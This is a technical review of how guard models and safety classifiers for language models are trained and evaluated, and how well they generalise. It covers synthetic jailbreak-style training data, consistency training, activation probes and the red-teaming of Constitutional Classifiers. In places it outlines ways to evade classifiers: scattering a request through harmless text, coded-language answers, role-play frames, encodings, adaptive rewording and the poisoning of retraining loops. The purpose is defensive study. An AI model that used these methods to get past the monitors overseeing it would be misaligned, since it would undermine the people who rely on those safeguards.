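Anthropic hasn't released its classifiers, so outside researchers can't retrain or examine them. Astroware AI, a small American company, released the weights of HaloGuard 1.0 in July 2026 and described its data in much more detail. Its constitution covers a far wider area than chemical weapons, with 46 policies divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Of the 46 policies, 29 concern harmful content and 17 describe ordinary harmless requests. The data has 1,259,451 records:

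| Type of prompt | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless but close to a harmful topic | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The two groups of harmless prompts address different false alarms. Prompts close to a harmful topic should keep the classifier from blocking legitimate questions that use the same words as prohibited ones. Ordinary prompts should keep it from treating unusual formatting or a rude tone as a sign of harm.

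For each harmful subcategory, the constitution lists the words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate requests most likely to be mistaken for harmful ones. The entries on arson, for example, include campfire skills and fire investigation reports. The same policy has a section on figurative language, with phrases such as "kill it in the market". The generator uses these lists to decide where to put harmless examples, which would be hard with a dozen broad categories.

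The generator writes a harmful prompt and its harmless twin together, so that both have the same style and vocabulary. The twin approaches the topic from one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or the origin of a word. The software reports an error if a harmful subcategory has no harmless counterpart, but this check doesn't ensure that every prompt has a twin. In the source pool from which the developers compiled the final data, 231,231 records are linked to a partner.

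The nine angles could introduce a new shortcut. The developers require each harmless counterpart to name four to six real laws, cases, agencies or similar references. If those names carry over into the prompts, the classifier could learn to treat requests that mention a statute as harmless. The pipeline partly guards against this by giving some harmful prompts an educational or research pretext, but the developers don't test whether that is enough.

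Prompts written by language models tend to be cleaner and more grammatical than those of real users. To counter this, the generator imitates the tone and length of prompts from existing datasets, such as ToxicChat and WildGuard's training data. It does this for both prompts in a pair, so a polished style doesn't indicate either label. A further rewrite makes some prompts less tidy.

Length needs separate control because generated prompts usually come out about one length band longer than the pipeline requests. The developers compensate by requesting shorter prompts, and they set limits that preserve terse and fragmentary ones. This is one of the few measures in any of these projects that could help with keyword-only queries, but the developers give no results for very short prompts.

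The pipeline then adds two kinds of surface change. A language model applies more than 60 patterns typical of jailbreaks, including role-play, claims of authority and fictional frames. A program applies fixed transformations, such as encodings, table formats, odd spacing and changes of case. In the source pool, 74,419 records have a jailbreak pattern, 210,396 have a fixed transformation and 25,558 have both. The developers state that both sides of each pair get the same treatment. However, they don't break these counts down by label, and the released data no longer records which prompts were changed, so readers can't check from the published figures whether jailbreak patterns are equally common on both sides.

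Automatic checks remove refusals, malformed prompts and examples labelled harmless that ended up asking for prohibited help. One filter looked for refusals in English and missed one in Swahili, which entered the data as a harmless prompt. The developers replaced it with a filter that compares meanings across languages. In a trial with Amharic, a model meant to detect changes of intent rejected 29 of 30 translated harmful prompts, though other checks, including a manual review, found the translations accurate. The developers switched the model off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so in these languages a request that translation has softened is more likely to keep its harmful label.

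### What HaloGuard's results can't settle

In the developers' own tests on seven English benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 90.9%, an FPR of 4.3% and an FNR of 9.5%. They report an F1 of about 92% for the larger model, but give its FPR as 3.5% in some places and 4.7% in others. The smaller model's FPR depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since it was 22.1% on the English part of PolyGuardPrompts.

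The developers reviewed 1,420 errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses came from wrong benchmark labels. After correcting these labels, they put the smaller model's false negative rate at 3.1%. This figure may be too low, because they judged the labels by their own constitution and, like GLiGuard's developers, checked only the errors.

HaloGuard's biggest leads over other guards are on benchmarks whose training prompts also served as style examples. It beats the best competitor by 7.9 F1 points on ToxicChat and by 7.0 on WildGuardTest. On the three benchmarks whose prompts weren't used this way, it leads by 2.7 points on one, ties on another and trails by 1.3 on the third. Familiarity with the benchmarks' style may explain part of this pattern but probably not all of it. WildGuard was trained on data made for WildGuardTest and still scores 7.0 points lower than HaloGuard there.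 HaloGuard also trails the best competitor by 4.7 points on the first version of Aegis, even though it used that benchmark's training prompts too.

No ablation isolates the effect of the perturbed data. HaloGuard differs from its competitors in its starting model, policy and amount of data, as well as in its paired prompts and jailbreak-style frames, so we can't tell from its scores which of these made the difference. To test the pairs, the developers would need to train the same model on the same number of prompts, once with the harmless twins and once with unrelated harmless prompts in their place. They could test the frames in a similar way, by adding them to both harmful and harmless prompts in one version and only to harmful prompts in another. For both comparisons, they would need to report false alarms and missed harmful requests separately.

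The closest available evidence concerns a classifier that screens answers rather than prompts. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, first trained it on data in which 97.8% of the unsafe answers were unsafe from the first token. It could do well on such data by judging only the user's prompt. When tested on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are classified correctly, tossing a coin for each answer would score 25%.

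Lenin and colleagues then trained the classifier on 106,043 counterfactual answers built around its errors, and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false alarms fell by 38%. This suggests that counterfactuals can correct a shortcut once a developer has identified it. However, the method also added more data and averaged the weights, and about half of the new unsafe answers became harmful only partway through. The counterfactual pairing may therefore explain only part of the gain, and the result may not carry over to classifiers that read prompts.

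## Does training on them help against variants the classifier has not seen?

Training on perturbed prompts usually helps a classifier handle other prompts perturbed in the same way. The benefit is less reliable for new kinds of rewording, and most studies don't test what happens when someone keeps changing a prompt until it gets through.

### Three tests of increasing difficulty

Suppose the school trains its classifier on prohibited and permitted prompts rewritten in a pirate's voice. It can then test the classifier in three ways:

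1. New examples of a trained perturbation. The test prompts use the pirate's voice again, but on topics that weren't in the training data.
2. A held-out perturbation. The test prompts use a kind of rewording that the school kept out of training, such as legal language.
3. An adaptive opponent. A pupil sees each verdict and uses it to decide what to try next.

The tester chooses held-out perturbations in advance, and their difficulty depends on how far they are from the trained ones. An adaptive opponent instead searches for whatever the classifier handles worst, and does better than fixed test sets suggest. Fomin reports in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) that Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences in 2025.

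To measure whether training on some perturbations helps against others, researchers have to compare the same classifier with and without that training. A good result on a held-out perturbation isn't enough, because a classifier can do well without the training. BioSafe-Guard, for example, caught at least 80% of each kind of rewritten toxin-design prompt after training on 600 prompts with no perturbations.

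### Training guard models to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos made this comparison for six guard models: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. They paraphrased chatbots' answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about classifiers that screen prompts. They tested the guards on ordinary paraphrases like those used in training and on four styles not used in training, but not against an adaptive opponent.

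Their method needs no labels. A language model writes several paraphrases of an answer, and the guard gives each one a safety score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, where a high score means safe. The training then pulls all the scores towards a common target $\hat p$ by minimising their average distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

The result depends heavily on the target score used in training. If five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, where higher means safer, a guard with a threshold of 0.5 classifies three as unsafe and two as safe. Training toward the mean, 0.55, would teach the guard to classify all five as safe, while training toward the median, 0.40, would teach it to classify all five as unsafe.

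Pinneri and Louizos propose a "skew-aware" target, which depends on whether the scores have a long tail on one side. The calculation first converts each score to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 2.20 and 2.94. It then measures the skew from the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the sorted list:

$$\text{skew}=\frac{Q_3+Q_1-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}=\frac{2.20-0.85+0.82}{2.20+0.85}\approx 0.71$$

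The positive result means that most scores are low and a few are much higher, so the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.30, and the loss is 0.29. If most scores were high and a few much lower, the target would be the 75th percentile. For a roughly symmetric set, it would be the 40th, which is slightly cautious.

Because the target comes from the guard's own scores, the method can make a wrong verdict more consistent. If a guard wrongly scores most paraphrases of a harmful answer as safe, the target will be a high safety score, and training will raise the few correct scores toward it.

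Consistency can also be the wrong goal if a paraphrase changes the meaning, as when "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access". Training lowered Llama Guard 3's score for the second sentence from 0.90 to 0.44. The guard now classifies both sentences as unsafe, although the second seems to be a harmless sentence about security.

### Why averaging gave a trivial result

The mean was the best target when judged only by label flips. The table shows how often labels flipped among answers with middling scores, and the relative change in accuracy on BeaverTails, a human-labeled benchmark.

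| Target | Larger models: flip rate | Larger models: accuracy | Smaller models: flip rate | Smaller models: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.8% | −0.7% | 3.2% | −1.3% |
| Median | 30.6% | −0.6% | 12.0% | −1.5% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | +2.8% | 31.7% | +2.4% |

Training towards the mean pushed scores towards "safe". For some models, this left no answers in the confidently unsafe group, so the researchers couldn't calculate a flip rate for it.

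The paper doesn't test why the scores drifted upwards, but the flips before training suggest a reason. Paraphrasing flipped a far larger share of the confidently unsafe answers than of the confidently safe ones, so many of the sets with mixed verdicts combined an original the guard judged unsafe with some paraphrases it judged safe. A few very high scores can lift the mean of such a set above the threshold. The training also recalculates the target from the guard's current scores at each step, so an upward drift can raise later targets and push the scores up further.

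### How much the flip rates fell

With the skew-aware target, the average label flip rate fell for every model:

| Guard model | Average flip rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
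| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Each average gives equal weight to three groups of answers: confidently unsafe (scores up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 and above). For two of the trained models, the published average differs by more than three percentage points from the average of the three published group rates. The average of the group rates is 27.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 5.3% for Granite Guardian 8B.

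Equal weights are a larger problem, because the groups seem to differ greatly in size. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the sizes, but their percentages hint at them. The untrained Granite Guardian 8B had a flip rate of 0.06% among confidently safe answers, which is possible only if that group contained more than 1,500 answers. The rates for confidently unsafe answers look like fractions of small numbers, such as 35.71%, which is 5 out of 14, so a few dozen answers may determine a third of the average.

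The paper also splits the answers into two groups at a threshold of 0.5. Among answers that Llama Guard 3 8B scored as unsafe, the label flip rate fell from 59.1% to 50.0%. Among those it scored as safe, the rate rose from 0.5% to 1.6%, and it also rose for four of the other five models. If the two groups stayed the same size, Llama Guard's overall flip rate fell only if at least 10% of answers were in the unsafe group. The actual share was probably much smaller, so the overall rate may well have risen.

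As with temperature scaling, changes in group membership complicate all of these comparisons, because each model's own scores determine the groups.

The accuracy results are better evidence of a real improvement because they rely on human labels. Five models gained between 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points, and the sixth lost 0.1. Even after training, both versions of ShieldGemma got fewer than half of the verdicts right.

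Pinneri and Louizos also found that the training changed calibration. They measured this with the expected calibration error, which sorts the $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ by score and compares the accuracy in each group with the guard's average confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.19 for the smaller Llama Guard and from 0.26 to 0.18 for the larger one. ShieldGemma improved slightly. Both Granite Guardian models, which had been the best calibrated, got worse, and the smaller one's error nearly doubled, from 0.05 to 0.09. The paper's claim that robustness training improves calibration therefore doesn't hold for every model tested.

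### Four styles kept out of training

To test whether the improvement extends to held-out perturbations, the researchers had answers rewritten in Shakespearean English, legal language, an overly dramatic style and pirate talk. These are the label flip rates before and after training:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
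| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

The flip rate fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons and rose in four. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalise, which is fair for ShieldGemma and the smaller Granite Guardian but too strong for the other three models. After training, both Llama Guard models flipped more often on confidently safe answers, and the larger Granite Guardian flipped more often in two of the three groups.

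If the original verdicts are right, Llama Guard seems to have become less likely to miss harmful answers written in an unusual style, but more likely to flag harmless ones.

Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the unsafe groups were probably tiny. All twelve percentages in that column match fractions with a denominator of 33 or less, which would be very unlikely if the groups were large. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the simplest matching fractions are 7 out of 12 before training and 10 out of 27 after. Their Wilson intervals, 32% to 81% and 22% to 56%, overlap so much that the fall could easily be due to chance. The six models together give stronger evidence because the rate fell in every one, although they may well have been given the same answers.

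The trained models were still much less consistent on the new styles than on ordinary paraphrases. Among confidently safe answers, the trained Llama Guard 3 8B had a flip rate of 0.6% on ordinary paraphrases and 10.0% on the new styles. The same small language model wrote both the training paraphrases and the test variants, so the variants may resemble the training paraphrases in wording. Pinneri and Louizos recommend a further test with variants written by people.

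### The same kind of attack in a new place

Training on an attack can also make a classifier more robust when the attack appears in a different subject area and a different part of the conversation. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 language models to answer a classification question with a single token. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on harmful requests about computer security, with text added to the user's message to mislead it. They then tested it on transcripts of AI agents at work, with similar misleading text in one of the AI's own messages. The training made the classifier more robust there too.

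This test falls somewhere between testing on new examples of a trained perturbation and testing on a held-out one, because the misleading text was similar to that used in training. The improvement also depended partly on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In their main experiments, Martin and Roger chose the learning rate that gave the best results on the agent test set when they trained on agent transcripts. A service can't tune its training on an attack nobody has seen yet, so it might gain less.

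Training on one classification task also helped with another when no attack was involved. A model trained only on computer-security requests improved at finding dangerous actions in agent transcripts by 75% as much as one trained directly on such transcripts. Training on less similar tasks generally helped less. When only a few agent transcripts were available, adding security requests improved the results even at 14 requests per transcript.

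However, some of the carry-over was unwanted. Martin and Roger trained a model with instructions to flag only cyberattacks, but it also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation. When they changed the question to "is the user French?", the model kept answering "yes" to harmful security requests, though it had answered correctly before the training.

These failures matter for any test on held-out perturbations, because a classifier that has become more likely to flag any prompt will catch more unfamiliar attacks. This will look like generalisation if the test contains only harmful prompts. Martin and Roger largely corrected both failures by training the model afterwards on ordinary instructions, which slightly reduced its accuracy on the original task.

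### Probes on unfamiliar data

A classifier can fail on new data even if nobody has tried to disguise the prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained activation probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. The researchers then tested the probes on collections not used in training: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The table gives four of the fourteen results.

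| Main model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

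Every probe flagged fewer than half of the prompts in each harmful collection. The Gemma probe in the last row was more likely to flag a harmless prompt from Dolly than a harmful one from HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful words in the prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the altered prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless versions to change their structure as well, most of the false alarms disappeared. For example, the Llama probe's false positive rate on the altered AdvBench prompts fell from 79% to 4%. The probes had evidently relied on how harmful prompts are typically phrased. They also reacted to trigger words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

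When the researchers asked three of the main models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes therefore failed to use information that was available in the models.

This experiment is close to a worst case. The researchers used at most 500 prompts from each collection, and because the harmful prompts came from one source and the harmless prompts from another, a classifier could use any difference between the sources to tell them apart. Even a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases got between 84% and 100% right on data like its training data.

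### Leaving out one source at a time

More varied training data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Fomin combined 18 datasets with 105,000 samples in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. He merged two closely related datasets, trained probes on all but one of the resulting 17, tested them on the one he had left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For comparison, he ran the usual test, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

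| Main model | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random harmful one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of this increase may come from how it was calculated, because the 8.8% figure combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ.

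The results behind the averages differ widely between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probes caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at AI agents, but only 42.8% of the prompts in HarmBench. They flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and 17.4% of the ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. With Qwen 3.5 2B as the main model, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A service therefore can't tell much from a good average about how a probe will perform on its own traffic.

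Variety in the training data seems to help. Fomin's Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts without having trained on AdvBench, while the best of the Llama 3.1 8B probes that Wang and colleagues tested caught 41.7%. The two probes differ in other ways, and some of Fomin's other datasets may contain prompts similar to those in AdvBench, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

A probe could take a shortcut by recognising which dataset a sample came from. A separate classifier, using the same kind of activations as the Llama probe, identified a sample's dataset with 89.1% accuracy. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so for those the dataset alone determines the correct label. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUROC hardly changed. He therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

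He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some samples more weight and removing the activation directions that best identify a dataset. The best raised average performance on left-out datasets by 0.7 percentage points and the worst lowered it by 1.75, so none came close to closing the gap.

Developers who generate synthetic data can apply the same test. If one language model writes all the training and test prompts, the test measures performance on a familiar source, even when every seed is new. Leaving out one generator at a time, as well as one kind of perturbation, would show how much the classifier depends on a particular model's style. Fomin's test uses fixed prompts, however, and he warns that even a classifier with a small gap may be vulnerable to an adaptive opponent.

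### Guard models on newly written prompts

Outside researchers, who usually can't leave a dataset out of a guard model's training, can write new prompts to test it instead. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that this model generalises best.

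Scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable because about 93% of the new prompts are harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. A guard that allows almost everything will score lower on the new set because fewer of its prompts are harmless, even if the guard misses harmful prompts at the same rate in both. The published results allow an approximate comparison for harmful prompts alone. The table gives ranges because Young doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard allowed.

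| Guard model | Public set: accuracy | New set: accuracy | Public set: harmful caught | New set: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
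| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three best guards still show large losses. Llama Guard's apparent drop of 26 percentage points disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost little because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts to begin with, and it also misclassified a third of the harmless ones. Because both guards do poorly on both sets, their small gaps aren't a reason to choose them.

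It is also unclear why the best guards did worse on the new prompts. Their developers may have trained them on the public prompts or similar ones, but Young acknowledges that his results don't prove this. The new prompts were also a different and probably harder kind, presenting requests as academic research or business tasks. Some labels are debatable too. One example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many policies would permit.

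### Retraining on new attacks

Instead of trying to anticipate every perturbation, a developer can retrain the classifier soon after a new one appears. *Rapid Response* (2024) introduced a method for this:

1. A check on the main model's answers, or a person, finds an attack that got past the classifier.
2. A language model writes many variants of the attack.
3. The developer fine-tunes the classifier on these variants, together with harmless prompts.

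If the school found that pupils were getting essays by asking for "five hundred words I can hand in", it could generate similar requests and retrain its classifier within days, without waiting to collect more examples from pupils. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses this method to protect some of its models.

*Rapid Response* tested retraining against both new examples of the attacks used for retraining and other kinds of attack. Fine-tuning a guard model substantially reduced the success rate of both, though refusals of harmless prompts rose modestly. Generating the variants was important for generalising from only a few examples. The result for other kinds of attack is more encouraging because it suggests that the guard learned more than the particular form it was trained on.

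Retraining can start only after someone notices an attack, so it doesn't help against the attack's first successful uses or against attacks that nobody detects. Attackers can switch to a different attack after the classifier is retrained, so a service has to keep retraining for as long as people find new ones.

Each round of retraining can also introduce new errors. A small rise in false alarms may be acceptable once, but several could add up until the classifier blocks a noticeable share of ordinary users. The developer can check for new errors by running the old and new versions on the same permitted and prohibited prompts and counting the negative flips, which are prompts that the old version classified correctly and the new one does not. Some of the permitted prompts should have the same form as the new attack. The developer should also protect the training data, since Huang and colleagues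 show that attackers can corrupt such a retraining loop through the examples it collects.

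## How do deployed systems balance missed requests against false alarms?

A deployed screening service has to catch people who keep rewording a prohibited request to get it through, while keeping false alarms rare enough for ordinary users. Anthropic has published detailed results on both problems for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers.

### The 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues designed their prototype to be hard to break and accepted many false alarms. Red-teamers, who try to break a system at its developer's request, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the prohibited questions in a domain. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic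 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which is far too much for a public service.

The improved version covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's summary, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Compute costs rose by about 24%.

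The narrow policy helped keep false alarms low. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved methods with the prototype's wider policy, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

These results come from an input classifier and an output classifier working together. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, the main model alone gave harmful answers to about 14%. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%, probably because the red-teamers had reworded many prompts so heavily that they no longer made the original request.

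### Why the successor reads the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues found two ways to get past separate input and output classifiers. A user can scatter pieces of a request through a long harmless text and ask the model to reassemble them, so the input classifier doesn't detect the request. A user can also ask for the answer in coded language, so it looks harmless when the output classifier checks it.

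Suppose a pupil asks the homework helper for an essay on the French Revolution in which France is "the bakery" and the king is "the head baker". An output classifier receives what looks like a story about a bakery. An exchange classifier also receives the prompt that set up the code, so it can recognise the essay. It works in three steps:

1. It scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does.
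2. While the main model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

A scattered request often becomes visible in step 2, when the main model starts to put the pieces together.

Such disguises also make the main model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science exam fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

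Anthropic's existing input classifier worked as an exchange classifier without special training. However, it was larger than the old output classifier and now had to read every answer, so the classifiers' total compute use rose by 50%.

### How a cheap first stage can tolerate false alarms

To reduce computation, the final system screens all traffic with an activation probe, which can only escalate an exchange to a stronger classifier. The probe's false alarms use some extra computation but don't by themselves block an answer.

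Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that uses little compute escalates 5% of the permitted prompts and 98% of the harmful ones to a stronger classifier. The stronger classifier flags 1% of the permitted prompts and 97% of the harmful prompts that it receives.

| | Permitted prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the service | 999,000 | 1,000 |
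| Escalated by the cheap classifier | 49,950 | 980 |
| Flagged by the strong classifier | 500 | 951 |

If the cheap classifier blocked every prompt it flagged, nearly 50,000 permitted prompts would go unanswered. Having the strong classifier decide which flagged prompts to block reduces that number to 500. If the strong classifier costs 100 times as much per prompt as the cheap one, using both costs about one sixteenth as much as running the strong classifier on every prompt.

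Let $f_1$ and $m_1$ be the cheap classifier's false positive and false negative rates, and $f_2$ and $m_2$ the strong classifier's rates on the prompts it receives. The rates for the whole system are

$$\text{FPR}=f_1f_2,\qquad \text{FNR}=1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$$

In the example, the combined false positive rate is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. The combined false negative rate is 4.9%, slightly less than the sum of the two classifiers' miss rates. The service should set the first classifier's threshold low, because the second classifier can correct the first one's false alarms but never receives the requests the first one misses.

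### When both stages miss the same prompts

Suppose people reword all 1,000 harmful prompts, and the lightweight classifier escalates only 600 of them. The strong classifier catches 97% of those, or 582, so the false-negative rate rises from 4.9% to 41.8%.

The service can lower the first classifier's threshold until it escalates 950 of the reworded prompts, along with 15% of permitted prompts. Whether this helps depends on how well the strong classifier handles the 350 additional harmful prompts it receives.

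| Cheap classifier's threshold | Harmful prompts escalated | Caught if the strong classifier copes with the rewording | Caught if it misses the same 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 582 | 582 |
| Lowered | 950 | 922 | 582 |

If both classifiers rely on the same trigger words, the strong classifier lets the extra 350 through, so the service runs the strong classifier on three times as much traffic without catching anything more.

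It helps to combine classifiers that make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the strong classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate text classifiers did. Their system scores escalated exchanges with a weighted average of the two, giving the probe 55% of the weight. But both are trained on data that Anthropic generates from its constitution, so a kind of rewording missing from that data could still get past both.

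### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic compared four systems. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities in each. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight target questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Compute, relative to separate classifiers | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts |
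|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the main model's compute, about one fortieth of what the single exchange classifier uses.

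The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking it. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, which would make the share of traffic falsely flagged lower than 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this figure with the 0.38% from 2025, but the two come from different policies and kinds of measurement. Compared with the company's later version of the separate classifiers, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.05%. The final system refuses more traffic than either of the two earlier exchange-classifier systems.

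Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. That is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the others. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the separate classifiers, there would still be about a 15% chance of it accounting for no more than one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the payments between tests, which makes the systems harder to compare.

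The result also doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. In the bounty programme, nobody found an attack that got the earlier two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic designed and ran the tests and used language models to grade the answers. British and American government institutes and the research group FAR.AI also tested various versions, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

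### Choosing a threshold from plain and reworded prompts

Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping refusals within three limits. The guarded system could refuse up to 5% of ordinary single-message prompts. Its refusal rate could exceed the unguarded model's by up to 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations and by up to 5 points on OR-Bench's prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless. None of these limits specifically covers harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, so thresholds that meet all three could still block many harmless role-play prompts.

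The school could avoid this gap by testing its classifier on plain and reworded prompts of both kinds. Suppose it gets these results:

| Threshold | Plain permitted prompts flagged | Reworded permitted prompts flagged | Plain prohibited prompts missed | Reworded prohibited prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.3% | 2% | 11% | 41% |

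If the school accepts false alarms on up to 3% of plain prompts and 5% of reworded ones, it should choose a threshold of 0.5. If it had tested only plain prompts, it would have chosen 0.3, where the classifier flags 12% of the reworded permitted prompts. If a 22% miss rate on reworded prohibited prompts is too high, the school needs a better classifier or a second stage, because a lower threshold would push false alarms above its limit.

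To estimate error rates in real use, the school also has to consider how often each group of pupils rewords its prompts, since pupils who want a prohibited essay have more reason to reword. If 60% of prohibited prompts and 2% of permitted ones are reworded, the classifier misses 15.2% of prohibited prompts and wrongly flags 1.08% of permitted ones at a threshold of 0.5. A test set with equal numbers of plain and reworded prompts would give a false-alarm rate of 3%, almost three times the rate in real use.

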